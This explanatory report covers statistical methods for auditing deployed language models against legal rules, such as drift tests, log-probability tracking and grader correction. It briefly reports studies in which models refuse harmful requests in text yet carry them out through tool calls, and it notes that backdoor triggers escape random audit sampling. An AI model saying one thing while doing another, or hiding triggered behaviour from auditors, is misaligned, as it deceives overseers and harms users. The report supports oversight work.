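# Anomaly detection in generated text and shifts in model behaviour as tools for enforcing AI rules

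## Rules about AI, and what its outputs can show

Language models are programs that write text, and a growing number of rules govern their use and output. Regulators, auditors, universities, conference chairs and AI companies look for signs of rule-breaking by searching this text for anomalies. An anomaly is an output, or a pattern across many outputs, that would be improbable if the system were working as approved. To recognise one, they compare later outputs with a baseline, which can be a set of outputs or a version of the model. An anomaly doesn't prove that someone broke a rule, because many innocent events can also produce one.

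A regulator that approves a model for public use may later have to determine whether it still follows the rules. *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024) describes a regulator that certifies a model after extensive safety testing, then worries that updates or deliberate changes will alter it. The regulator can reach the model only through an API, the interface that customers' software uses to send prompts and receive replies.

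Something close to this happened in the United States in June 2026. After learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around the safeguards on Claude Fable 5, the government placed export controls on that model and Claude Mythos 5, both of which the AI company Anthropic had released three days earlier. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company then trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that blocks dangerous requests, and the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the safeguards. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reported the model's return the next day. This was not a formal approval, and Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* points out that an executive order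 of 2 June expressly disclaims any authority to require licences or pre-clearance for AI models. But officials had examined a system and let it back onto the market, and someone may later want to know whether customers are still getting that system.

A regulator has to decide which parts of an AI system it approved, because the system's replies can change while the model's weights (the numbers that training sets) stay the same. Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for example, share one underlying model and differ in their safeguards. When the classifier blocks a request to Fable 5, Anthropic passes the request to a less capable model, Opus 4.8, so some replies come from a different model by design. Anthropic also expects to keep refining the classifier, which can change the replies further.

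Unannounced differences do occur. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) tested 31 endpoints (addresses at which a provider serves one named model) and found that the outputs of 11 differed statistically from those of the weights Meta released. In *KBF*, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) flagged 7 of 28 endpoints as inconsistent with the model they were supposed to serve. Neither figure shows how many cases involved cheating, because a provider might have compressed the weights to save money or set up the software wrongly.

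### Three kinds of rule

Some rules forbid people to use AI for a particular task. The University of Sydney prohibits AI-driven marks and grades in summative assessment, according to Internet Policy Review's *University AI updates need renewed academic approval*, and conference organisers have banned AI from peer review. Evidence of a breach has to come from the document's word choices, its statistical regularities, or perhaps a phrase that someone planted to reveal AI use. Even a fair and accurate grade breaks Sydney's rule if a machine awarded it, so the investigator has to infer where a text came from, often from one short sample and without knowing how the accused person writes unaided. If the output is only a mark, such as 67 out of 100, there is nothing to analyse.

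Other rules limit what a system may produce or do. One reply can show that a system broke an absolute rule, though people may still dispute whether the reply contains what the rule forbids. If a rule tolerates occasional failures, the evidence is the failure rate over many replies. To measure such a rate, Richter and colleagues use a behaviour function, a procedure that scores each reply from 0 to 1 for one behaviour, such as toxicity. They concede that no dependable score yet exists for deception or for deliberate underperformance in tests, and that prompts and replies alone may not be enough to build one.

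A provider may also have a duty to keep serving the assessed version of a model. It can breach this duty even if every individual reply is harmless, so showing a breach from outputs requires comparing many current replies with a baseline from the assessed version. That comparison is impossible if nobody saved a baseline at the time of approval and nobody can still run the old version. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) observe in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* that regulators carry out an initial assessment and then assume the API will keep serving the same model.

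A model's behaviour can get worse even when its version stays fixed. In medicine, Harvey's *Sharp focus* (2026) reports that the UK, the EU and the US have all spent 2026 moving oversight of AI from the approval process towards real-world use. A model that did well at one hospital may do worse at another with different patients, and the decline can go unnoticed for months. A technical specification from the European standards body ETSI, described in Help Net Security's *Audits for AI systems that keep changing* (2026), accordingly replaces the single assessment with repeated ones. A schedule, a model update, a shift in the data or an anomaly in performance can trigger a new round. The assessors draw on logs, test results, data samples and model parameters, which is far more than an outside customer sees.

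### Breaches committed by actions

Many models now act as agents, which means they can open files, run code, or call other software ("tools") to send money or change a record. A breach committed this way appears in the log of tool calls but may not appear in the reply.

Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, tested whether models that refuse harmful requests in chat still act on them when given tools. They wrote 2,304 prompts set in finance, healthcare, education and law, in matched groups of three. One prompt in each group was plain chat, another gave the model tools, and the third gave it tools and added pressure of the kind people use to talk a model out of its safeguards. Twenty small programs then checked the tool calls for forbidden actions, such as a payment whose approval field contained "skip_approval". The five models refused 44% to 76% of harmful requests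 in chat. Of the requests a model refused in chat, 10% to 52% led to an unsafe tool call once ordinary tools were available.

The low end of that range offers limited reassurance, because the model at 10%, Command R 7B, called a tool on only 11% of harmful requests, and every one of those calls was unsafe. The models are also fairly small, and the requests within a group differed in wording because the tool prompts named particular tools. The checks wrongly flagged 1.4% to 3.4% of harmless runs, depending on the model.

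A model's text and actions can even contradict each other within one turn. Among the harmful retrieval calls that seven models made in *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026), 33.6% came with a genuine written refusal. An auditor reading only the text would have counted these as good behaviour. A log of the model's tool calls is easier to judge, because a program can check it for calls to a forbidden function, as in *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026). However, getting the log is difficult, because whoever runs the agent usually holds it.

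### How a model produces text

A language model works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given all the text so far, it computes a number for every token in its vocabulary, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities. The software draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the computation for the next. The drawing is called sampling. If token *i* has logit $z_i$, its probability is

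$$P(i) = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

where *T* is the temperature, a setting that controls how adventurous the choice is. Take three candidate tokens with logits 2, 1 and 0. At temperature 1 their probabilities are about 67%, 24% and 9%. At temperature 0.5 the favourite rises to 87% and the outsider falls below 2%; at temperature 2 they stand at 51% and 19%. At temperature 0 the software always takes the favourite.

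A token's log probability is the logarithm of its probability at temperature 1. In this example, it is −0.41 for the favourite and −2.41 for the outsider. Surprisal is the log probability with its sign reversed, so it is larger for less expected tokens. Adding the log probabilities of a passage's tokens gives a convenient measure of how expected the whole passage was.

The text so far usually includes a system prompt, which is instructions that the provider or the business using the model places before the user's message. Changing the system prompt alters the probabilities without changing the weights. When Gupta and colleagues replaced a neutral system prompt with one that stressed safety, the share of refused requests that still ended in an unsafe call fell from 25% to 3% for Google's Gemma 3 27B, but hardly changed for Mistral 7B. Chauvin and colleagues describe three incidents in 2025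 in which users of the social network X received a version of the chatbot Grok with a modified system prompt. Grok's maker, xAI, blamed two on rogue employees and one on a bad update.

### Why two replies prove nothing

Because the software draws each token at random, the same prompt gives different replies. Even if the most likely token had a 90% probability at each of 50 steps, a reply made only of those tokens would appear about once in 200 attempts.

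In practice, setting the temperature to 0 does not remove all the randomness, although it should. For *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), the AI company Thinking Machines sent one model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and received 80 different texts. All the responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token they split, with 992 giving Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City", and further differences followed.

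The cause is the load on the server. Computers round off numbers as they add them, so the order of the additions slightly affects the total. A server handles many users' requests in batches, and the size of the batch affects that order. When two tokens are nearly tied, a rounding difference is enough to change which one the model picks, and the rest of the reply can change too. Thinking Machines got 1,000 identical replies using software that kept the order fixed, though it ran more slowly.

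The most common of the 80 texts appeared 78 times, so two replies picked at random from the thousand would differ more than nine times in ten, even though the same unchanged model produced them all. A regulator who finds that today's reply is worded differently from last June's therefore learns nothing about whether the model changed. Matching replies don't prove that the model is unchanged either, since two different models can easily give the same short answer.

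The regulator can collect many replies, but an outsider generally has only black-box access, meaning it can send prompts and read replies but can't see the weights. Some providers also return the log probabilities of the few most likely tokens. Chauvin and colleagues found that 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a large gateway to model providers, returned between 5 and 20 of them. Even these numbers fluctuate from one request to the next. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) notes that a provider can mix several models behind one address, which makes a substitution harder to detect.

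### A test with twenty replies

Suppose the approved model is meant to tell users who ask about chest pain to see a doctor. At approval, the regulator saved ten replies, and one left out this advice. Today it collects ten more under the same settings, and six leave it out. The model may have become worse, or the difference may be due to chance.

A two-sample test starts from the null hypothesis that nothing has changed, so both sets of replies come from the same distribution. If that is true, the labels "then" and "now" are arbitrary, and every division of the twenty replies into two groups of ten was equally likely. There are 184,756 such divisions, and in 5,291 of them, at least six of the seven faulty replies land in the "now" group. That proportion, 2.9%, is the p-value, which is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the null hypothesis is true. It is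 not the probability that the model is unchanged. To calculate that, the regulator would also need to know how often providers change their models.

Before looking at the replies, the regulator should set a limit, commonly 5%, and raise an alarm only if the p-value falls below it. The limit caps the false positive rate, the share of innocent cases that the test flags. At 5%, a regulator that ran such a test once on each of 200 unchanged endpoints could still expect up to ten false alarms. The regulator must also choose its question beforehand. The p-value of 2.9% comes from testing whether the advice is now missing more often. If the regulator had tested for a change in either direction, the p-value would have been 5.7%, and the same twenty replies would have raised no alarm.

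Power, the probability that a test detects a real change of a given size, is low with twenty replies. Suppose the true rate of missing advice had tripled from 10% to 30%. The one-directional test would detect the change only about 14% of the time with ten replies on each side, but more than 90% of the time with a hundred on each side. A small test that detects no change is therefore weak evidence that the provider has kept the rule.

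Practical tests use more of the text than one yes-or-no feature. Gao and colleagues compared the wording of whole replies to 25 prompts, with an average of ten samples per prompt from each of the two sources being compared. Their best test had a median power of 77.4% against changes such as compressing the weights or adding a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern in the word choices. It was much weaker against one of the mildest changes, a small reduction in numerical precision. Some differences are too small for a regulator to care about, so Richter and colleagues let the auditor set a tolerance. The null hypothesis is then that the behaviour has changed by no more than that amount.

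### From an anomaly to a breach

To conclude that a provider broke a rule, an investigator has to make three inferences: from the data to an anomaly, from the anomaly to its cause, and from the cause to a breach. The chest-pain test covers only the first. A low p-value is evidence against chance as the explanation for the six faulty replies, but it does not rule out any other explanation, such as new weights, an edited system prompt, a different safety classifier or an update to the server software.

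Finding the cause of an anomaly usually takes information that the replies do not contain. Chauvin and colleagues queried 189 endpoints every hour for more than four months and identified 37 suspected changes. Their method cannot distinguish a new model from new infrastructure. One of the 37 was probably a superficial change in how the software turned tokens back into text, since the probabilities had stayed the same. When the researchers asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, two did not answer and two declined to share details. A regulator with the power to demand records would presumably learn more.

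Even when the cause of an anomaly is known, whether it breaches a rule depends on the rule's wording. Suppose a provider admits that it replaced its safety classifier. That may be a breach if the approval covered the whole system as served, but not if it covered only the weights. For Fable 5, a new classifier was part of what brought the model back. The same difficulty arises with bans on using AI. A conference chair may establish that a peer review contains a model's wording throughout, then learn that the reviewer wrote a draft and had the model correct the English. Whether that counts as using AI to review depends on how the organisers worded the ban.

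## Turning a prohibition into a measured rate

A rule's wording also determines how much of it an auditor can check by reading replies. Most rules combine something that appears in a reply with something that doesn't, such as the provider's intention or the harm that followed. The auditor has to separate the two before measuring a rate, because even a rate based on millions of replies covers only the part that appears in them.

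### What the laws require

The EU's AI Act is the broadest of these laws. It places most duties on providers, which develop an AI system and market it under their own name, and some on deployers, which use a system professionally. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026 and moved several of its dates.

Most of the prohibitions in Article 5 have applied since 2 February 2025. One covers systems that use purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The technique must also distort people's behaviour, or aim to, by impairing their ability to make an informed decision, and it must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. Suppose a chatbot invents a deadline to hurry a customer into taking out a loan. The transcript would show the invented deadline, but not whether the customer would have taken the loan anyway or whether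 it caused her significant harm. To find out, an investigator would need an experiment with real people, or records of what happened to customers afterwards.

From 2 December 2026, Article 5 will also prohibit AI systems that generate realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, and systems that generate child sexual abuse material. These bans mainly concern images, video and audio, but their wording comes closer to a statistical test than anything else in the article. A provider breaks them if generating such material is the system's intended purpose. It also breaks them if the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards and such material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" that requires no significant technical modification.

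A tester can measure reproducibility by repeating requests and counting how many succeed. However, a picture doesn't show whether the person in it consented. In the recitals, the explanatory passages before the articles, the European Parliament and Council treat safeguards as adequate if they match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of such material. The law sets no maximum success rate, so a tester who succeeds on 3 requests in 1,000 can't tell from that rate alone whether the safeguards are adequate. For deployers, whether there is a breach depends on purpose. The recitals exclude accidental generation, so the same output can be a breach for one user but not for another.

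Article 50, on transparency, has applied since 2 August 2026. Providers must mark synthetic text, images, audio and video in a form that software can read, and must make them detectable as AI output. Providers whose systems were on the market before that date have until 2 December 2026 to comply with the marking duty. According to the European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), a provider that marks its outputs but offers no way to detect the marks has not complied.

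Outsiders can check compliance with much of this duty. They can generate texts with the provider's system, run the provider's detector on them and count the misses, then run it on human writing and count the false alarms. The Commission defines reliability as accuracy under normal conditions, and robustness as accuracy after common alterations and deliberate attacks, so an auditor needs separate figures for untouched and altered texts. The acceptable error rate remains open, because the duty applies only as far as is technically feasible, given the costs and the state of the art.

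The Commission also published a voluntary code of practice. Its press release, *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026), describes the code as a set of practical steps for complying. *EU AI Act update*, by the law firm Stephenson Harwood, reports that the Commission and the AI Board, which brings together the member states, consider the code an adequate way to demonstrate compliance. It adds that companies that don't sign may expect closer scrutiny.

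An auditor has to know the exceptions first, or they will count lawful outputs as failures. The European Commission says the marking duty doesn't cover single words, image captions, source code, messages that pass only between machines, or an agent's intermediate reasoning. It also doesn't cover systems that only assist with standard editing or don't substantially alter what the user supplied. To recognise those cases, an auditor needs the user's input as well as the output.

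A separate part of Article 50 requires deployers to disclose AI-generated text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest. They are exempt if the text has undergone human review or editorial control and someone holds editorial responsibility for it. A detector might indicate that a model wrote the text, but the text itself doesn't show whether an editor read it before publication.

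Under Article 72, providers of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, must collect and analyse performance data throughout the system's life after release and use it to check that the system still complies. The requirements for high-risk systems will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses that the Act lists, including hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate. The Commission must publish guidance on monitoring plans by 2 September 2027. The guidance will include only a voluntary template, because the legislators wanted providers to be able to tailor monitoring to their own organisation. Two makers of hiring software may therefore measure different things. A provider can use stored outputs to calculate how often a system rejects applicants from each group, if someone recorded the groups, but not to find out whether a rejected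 applicant would have done the job well.

Under China's labelling measures, in force since 1 September 2025, an anomaly in a text can lead to a public warning without proof of where the text came from. Providers must put visible labels on AI-generated content and hidden ones in the file's metadata, the descriptive data stored with it. Platforms that host users' posts must check the metadata and, if it shows that AI generated the content, label the post as generated. If only the user declares this, the platform labels the post as possibly generated. If there is neither a metadata label nor a declaration, but the platform finds a visible label or other traces of generation, it labels the post as suspected of being generated. A missing visible label doesn't prove that the provider broke the rules, since users may request unlabelled content if they accept the duty to label it themselves. The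 provider must log these requests, so its records are needed to tell whether it broke the rules.

California's AI Transparency Act requires providers with more than a million monthly users to offer a free detection tool. The tool must let anyone check whether the provider's own system created or altered an image, video or audio recording, but it doesn't have to cover text. A 2025 amendment set the start date at 2 August 2026. An auditor can test the tool on files of known origin, but even a perfect tool can't show whether content came from another company's system.

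### Writing the question

A violation rate is the number of violations divided by the number of replies, so an auditor must be able to decide whether each reply is a violation. For example, the first paragraph of Article 50 requires providers to design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. A reply that never mentions AI is not evidence of a breach, because the website may display a notice above the chat window. A reply that claims to come from a human is much better evidence, so the auditor could check whether each reply states or implies that a human is writing.

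Two people will answer this question differently until someone settles the borderline cases. For example, the chatbot may sign itself "Anna from customer service", or play a human detective in a story the user requested. The auditor should settle such cases in a written guide with examples before looking at the replies under audit. Otherwise, the auditor can too easily draw the line wherever it gives the expected result. These choices also determine how closely the count matches what the law prohibits. If the guide excludes stories that users asked for, the count comes closer to measuring actual deception, since those users know what they are talking to.

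The detective example also shows why a grader needs the prompt. The reply "No, I'm a real person" is harmless in a story but false in a customer service chat. Richter and colleagues therefore define the behaviour function to take both the prompt and the reply, though a given function may ignore the prompt.

The choice of denominator can change the result a thousandfold. Suppose a user asks whether the chatbot is human in one conversation out of 1,000, and the chatbot falsely says yes half the time. The provider can truthfully report a rate of 0.05% of all conversations, and a critic 50% of those in which the user asked. The second figure seems more relevant to a duty to inform people, because it covers the users who were in doubt. The first is still needed to estimate how many people the chatbot misled.

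The violation rate per reply also differs from the rate per conversation. If each reply independently has a 0.1% chance of breaking the rule, a conversation with twenty replies has about a 2% chance of containing a violation.

### Choosing the prompts

Prompts can come from a test set written or collected in advance, or from the requests that users actually send. To study toxicity, Richter and colleagues had each model continue prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, a public test set of sentence openings from the web. They scored the continuations with Perspective API, a Google service that rates how toxic a text is.

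With a test set, an auditor can give two systems identical prompts, and other people can repeat the work. Test sets also make rare situations easier to study. The auditor in the example above would need about 100,000 random conversations to find 100 in which the user asks whether the chatbot is human, but could write 100 such prompts in a day. However, the results describe only the test set. If a chatbot fails on half of a set of prompts designed to make it fail, that doesn't show how often ordinary users encounter the failure. Some test sets are also legally risky to use. The recitals to the new Article 5 bans permit red-teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke forbidden outputs) for child sexual abuse material only where national law provides a defence.

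Real traffic shows what users experience, including requests that no test designer would think of. But it contains private conversations, and usually only the provider has it. A provider that chooses which conversations to hand over can determine the result, so a regulator should insist on a random sample. In the EU, the amended AI Act lets the AI Office, the Commission's supervisory body for AI, order companies it supervises to give access to their systems and retain data. The Office supervises most systems whose maker also developed the underlying model, and AI on the largest online platforms and search engines.

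Whether to measure the rate on real traffic or on a test set depends on the rule. Article 72 is about performance in use, so traffic suits it better. The new Article 5 bans require safeguards that take account of foreseeable misuse. Ordinary users rarely attempt such misuse, so a random sample of traffic would contain few relevant requests, and a hostile test set suits those bans better. For marking, the Commission's definition of reliability refers to the whole variety of content a system generates, so testing only news articles would not be enough.

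An auditor can also combine the two sources by measuring a violation rate for each type of prompt and weighting it by that type's share of traffic:

$$\text{overall rate} = \sum_k (\text{share of type } k) \times (\text{violation rate for type } k)$$

Suppose 0.1% of conversations include the question about being human, and the model breaks the rule in 50% of those and 0.02% of the rest. The overall rate is then 0.05% plus about 0.02%, or roughly 0.07%. This method is useful when privacy keeps the auditor from reading real conversations, because the auditor writes the test prompts and the provider only has to disclose how common each type of prompt is. But the auditor has to trust the provider's count and assume that the model breaks the rule as often on the test prompts as on real prompts of the same type.

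That assumption can fail because wording affects results even when the task stays the same. When Richter and colleagues added worked examples to their translation prompts, Llama 3's average score rose from 0.168 to 0.177 on BLEU, which measures how much a translation's wording overlaps with a reference translation. Changing only the sampling settings also shifted the model's toxicity scores slightly. An auditor should therefore record the exact prompts, the system prompt if it is known, and the temperature. Otherwise, a later auditor may think they are testing a different model when only the prompts or settings have changed.

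### Building a behaviour function and checking it

People can read 500 replies and answer the question for each, but not 50,000. At that scale, the auditor needs a behaviour function to answer it automatically. The simplest one flags any reply that contains a phrase from a list, such as "I'm a real person". Anyone can inspect the list, and the same text always gets the same result. But this function would miss "last time I checked, I had a pulse", and it would wrongly flag "I can't claim that I'm a real person".

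A trained classifier such as Perspective API handles varied wording better. Auditors also increasingly use a language model as the grader, giving it the question, the written guide and the reply. This method is flexible, but the model may give different verdicts on the same reply, and its provider may update it during a long audit. Using a saved copy of an open model prevents such updates.

Many graders return a score, so the auditor has to choose a threshold to turn it into a yes or no. A lower threshold catches more violations but also flags more innocent replies. Richter and colleagues kept the scores themselves and compared their distributions, which retains more information for detecting a change. Enforcing a prohibition still requires a threshold, and the auditor should choose it using replies other than those being audited.

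A grader can also measure something other than what its name suggests. In the translation experiment, Llama 3 sometimes misinterpreted the instructions or added unnecessary English text, which may have lowered its scores. A low BLEU score could therefore mean a poor translation or a good one with extra English text. The auditor can find such problems only by reading replies with high and low scores and checking what produced those scores.

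To check a grader, at least two people should label a sample of replies independently, without seeing the grader's verdicts. Their raw agreement can be misleading when violations are rare. If each of them flagged 2% of replies completely at random, they would still agree on about 96%, because they would both pass nearly everything. A common remedy is Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond what chance would produce:

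$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. If the two people agree on 98% of replies, kappa is only about 0.49, roughly halfway between chance and perfect agreement. A value that low usually means the guide is unclear. No grader can be better than the human labels used to check it. Some disagreement may remain even with a good guide, because lawyers also disagree about what counts as deceptive.

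Once the human labellers have settled their disagreements, the auditor compares their labels with the grader's verdicts. This gives the grader's false positive rate and its sensitivity, the share of real violations it flags.

Sensitivity is the harder of the two to measure. If 1% of replies break the rule, a random sample of 1,000 contains about ten violations. A grader that catches nine of the ten has a measured sensitivity of 90%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 55% to almost 100%. Auditors can get more violations to test on by provoking the system or writing examples themselves. But these examples tend to be blatant, and a grader that catches 90% of blatant violations may catch far fewer subtle ones.

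### Correcting for an imperfect grader

The share of replies that a grader flags is usually not the share that break the rule. If *p* is the true rate of violations, *s* the grader's sensitivity and *q* its false positive rate, the flagged rate *f* is made up of violations that the grader caught and innocent replies that it flagged by mistake:

$$f = ps + (1-p)q$$

Solving for *p* gives the correction:

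$$p = \frac{f - q}{s - q}$$

Suppose a grader flags 2% of replies, with a sensitivity of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%. The true violation rate is then (2% − 1%) / (90% − 1%), or about 1.1%. In a sample of 10,000 replies, about 112 would be violations, and the grader would catch 101 of them. It would also flag 99 of the 9,888 compliant replies, so almost half of the 200 flagged replies would not be violations. The corrected rate is a fair estimate of how often the system breaks the rule, but anyone who intends to act on individual replies has to read them first.

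When violations are rare, the estimate depends heavily on the false positive rate. The table keeps the flagged rate at 2% and the sensitivity at 90%.

| Grader's false positive rate | Corrected rate of violations |
|---|---|
| 0.5% | 1.7% |
| 1.0% | 1.1% |
| 1.5% | 0.6% |
| 2.0% | 0% |

Sensitivity matters much less here. If it were 80% instead of 90%, the corrected rate would rise only from 1.1% to 1.3%.

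An auditor therefore needs many innocent replies to measure the false positive rate precisely. Suppose the grader flags ten of 1,000 replies that people have judged innocent. The measured false positive rate is 1%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.5% to 1.8%. The corrected rate could then be anywhere from 0.2% to 1.7%, too wide a range to be much use. With 100 flags in 10,000 innocent replies, the range for the corrected rate narrows to between 0.9% and 1.3%. Neither range for the corrected rate accounts for chance error in the 2% itself or uncertainty about the sensitivity.

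Sometimes the formula gives a negative number, because the grader flagged fewer replies than its false positive rate predicts. If the difference is small, chance can explain it, and the data are consistent with no violations. If it is large, the grader's error rates on the audited replies probably differ from those measured during the check, and the correction assumes they are the same. A grader checked on English customer service chats may well have different error rates on medical questions or in Polish, so the auditor should check it again on replies like those under audit.

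### What a clean sample shows

Now suppose that the auditor collects *n* random replies and finds no violations. If the true rate is *p*, and the replies are independent, the probability of such a clean sample is $(1-p)^n$. The highest rate that remains reasonably compatible with the result is the one at which this probability falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

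If a sample of *n* replies contains no violations, the 95% upper limit on the violation rate is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.0. With 3,000 clean replies, the limit is 0.1%. If the true rate were higher, a sample of this size would contain no violations less than 5% of the time.

Under a limit of 0.1%, a service that sends ten million replies a day could break the rule 10,000 times a day without exceeding the limit. To support a claim that the violation rate is below one in a million, an auditor would need about three million replies with no violations, which would take almost five weeks to collect at one per second. Even then, the auditor could not conclude that the system never breaks the rule, since a single later violation would disprove it.

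One violation among the 3,000 replies would raise the upper limit from 0.1% to about 0.16%. That is still low, so an auditor should not try to explain the violation away. The auditor should also fix the sample size in advance. Someone who keeps collecting replies until the figures look good needs a sequential test, which allows for repeated checking.

The grader's errors affect these limits too. A grader that catches only half of all violations will produce a clean result more often than it should, so the limit doubles to 6/*n*. A grader with a false positive rate of 1% should flag about 30 of 3,000 compliant replies. If it flags none, something has probably gone wrong with the grader. A sample can therefore count as clean only if people have read every flagged reply and found no violation.

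The rule of three can also help estimate a violation rate without assuming anything about the grader's error rates. In the example with 10,000 replies and 200 flags, people could read all 200 and confirm the 101 violations. They could then read a random 1,000 of the 9,800 replies that the grader passed. If they found no violations there, the upper limit for the passed replies would be 0.3%, or about 29 replies. The estimate for all 10,000 replies would then be 101 to 130 violations, a rate of 1.0% to 1.3%. This method requires people to read 1,200 replies carefully, and it works only if they judge them correctly.

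### Prompts that the sample leaves out

The upper limit applies to the whole mixture of prompts that the auditor sampled, and the rate for some groups within it can be much higher. If 1% of a chatbot's users write in Welsh, a random sample of 3,000 prompts contains about 30 in Welsh. If none of the replies breaks the rule, the upper limit is 0.1% for all users together but about 10% for those who write in Welsh. A regulator who cares about a small group has to sample that group separately.

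Repeating prompts does not help much. An auditor who sends 30 prompts 100 times each also has 3,000 replies, but they are not independent, as the formula requires, because some prompts may trigger a violation nearly every time and others never. If no violations appear, the auditor has still tested only 30 prompts, so the upper limit on the share of prompts that trigger violations is again about 10%. When the aim is to cover many situations, 3,000 different prompts with one reply each are far more informative.

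Some violations occur only in response to a very particular prompt. A model may, for example, have a backdoor, a hidden trigger that switches on a behaviour the model doesn't otherwise show. Richter and colleagues acknowledge that their test is not designed to find such isolated behaviour, because it may never appear in general testing. Someone who knows the trigger can produce the violation every time, but if the trigger occurs in one prompt out of ten million, a random sample of 3,000 prompts has a 0.03% chance of including it.

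People who want a forbidden reply look for wording that works rather than sending random prompts, and they can try again when it fails. A request that succeeds only 1% of the time has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 independent attempts. If a ban depends on whether an outcome is reproducible, an auditor should therefore report how many attempts a determined user would need, as well as the average rate across ordinary prompts.

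## Checking that the deployed model is still the approved one

A violation rate describes only the model the auditor tested. If the provider has since switched to a cheaper model, every rate measured for the approval is out of date. Measuring them all again is expensive, so it makes sense to check first whether the model has changed.

The choice of test depends mainly on what the auditor can obtain. Every endpoint returns text, and some also return log probabilities. If the model is open-weight (anyone can download it), the auditor can run a trusted copy and compare its outputs with the endpoint's. The developer of a closed model such as Fable 5 keeps the weights private, so a regulator normally has to rely on outputs it saved when it approved the model.

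### With log probabilities

The cheapest test uses log probabilities. In the log probability tracking of Chauvin and colleagues, the auditor sends the prompt "x" and asks for a single token. The auditor ignores the token and keeps the list of log probabilities that comes with it.

Because these numbers fluctuate, the auditor sends the prompt several times at approval (ten, in the experiments) and again later, then averages the values for each token. If a token is missing from one of the lists, the auditor fills in the lowest value on that list, because the true value can't be higher. The test statistic is the mean absolute difference between the two sets of averages:

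$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \left|\bar{a}_i - \bar{b}_i\right|$$

Here *n* is the number of different tokens on the lists, $\bar{a}_i$ is the average log probability of token *i* at approval, and $\bar{b}_i$ is its average now. Suppose three tokens averaged −0.40, −2.40 and −2.90 at approval and now average −0.46, −2.28 and −3.02. The absolute differences are 0.06, 0.12 and 0.12, so *S* is 0.10.

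Whether 0.10 is large depends on how much the endpoint normally fluctuates. To check, the auditor reshuffles the "then" and "now" labels on the twenty lists many times, as in the chest-pain example, and recalculates *S* each time. This permutation test gives the p-value.

A one-letter prompt is enough because training or compressing a model usually changes nearly all of its weights, which shifts its probabilities even on unrelated prompts. Longer prompts, of up to 33 tokens, improved Chauvin and colleagues' results by only about one percentage point.

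The TinyChange benchmark measures the sensitivity of detection methods. It contains 58 altered variants of each of five open models, which have 0.5 to 8 billion weights. Some variants were fine-tuned, meaning trained further on new examples. Others had some of their weights removed or random noise added to their weights. Each method is scored by its AUC, the probability that it rates a changed model as more different from the original than an unchanged one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect method gives 1.

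Log probability tracking scored 0.915, and Gao and colleagues' model equality testing scored 0.670. A third method, which compared the models' accuracy on 100 algebra questions, scored 0.878. Its confidence interval overlaps heavily with that of log probability tracking, so the benchmark doesn't clearly show which of those two is more sensitive.

The difference in price is much clearer. At OpenAI's GPT-4.1 prices, sending "x" once an hour for a year costs $0.14, sending each of the 25 prompts for model equality testing on the same schedule costs $146, and sending the algebra questions costs $332. These prices cover one sample per prompt each hour, so an auditor on this budget needs ten hours to collect the ten samples for a full test.

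All the methods did poorly at detecting changes made with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by training a small add-on instead of the whole model. One LoRA step moved the weights of the smallest model about 3,000 times less than one step of ordinary fine-tuning, and 256 LoRA steps moved them only about as far as a single ordinary step. The steps in this benchmark were deliberately small, though, and a provider who wanted to change the model's behaviour noticeably would probably take larger ones.

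In the field study of 189 endpoints, hourly testing for four months meant nearly 3,000 tests per endpoint, so a 5% false positive rate would have produced about 150 false alarms on each. Chauvin and colleagues therefore used a much stricter rule. They compared each day's samples with the previous day's and raised an alarm only if *S* exceeded 1.0 and was at least 12 standard deviations above the endpoint's recent average. This rule probably misses small changes. The providers confirmed none of the 37 alarms, so it is unknown how many were false.

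Of the 37 suspected changes, 34 affected open-weight models, which users might expect to be more stable. However, companies that mainly host open models, such as Chutes and Nebius, ran about four-fifths of the endpoints, so most of the suspected changes would have been in open models anyway. None were found in the 19 endpoints run by OpenAI.

The main obstacle to this method is that most endpoints don't return log probabilities. Providers can also restrict the requests. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output from its GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, which rules out the one-token request there.

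### With text alone

Without log probabilities, the auditor has to infer the model's distribution from the replies it happens to give. In model equality testing, the auditor compares whole replies to the same prompt and counts the positions at which they have the same token. The test then asks whether replies from the same source resemble each other more than they resemble replies from the other source. The measure is called the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD:

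$$\text{MMD}^2 = E[k(x,x')] + E[k(y,y')] - 2E[k(x,y)]$$

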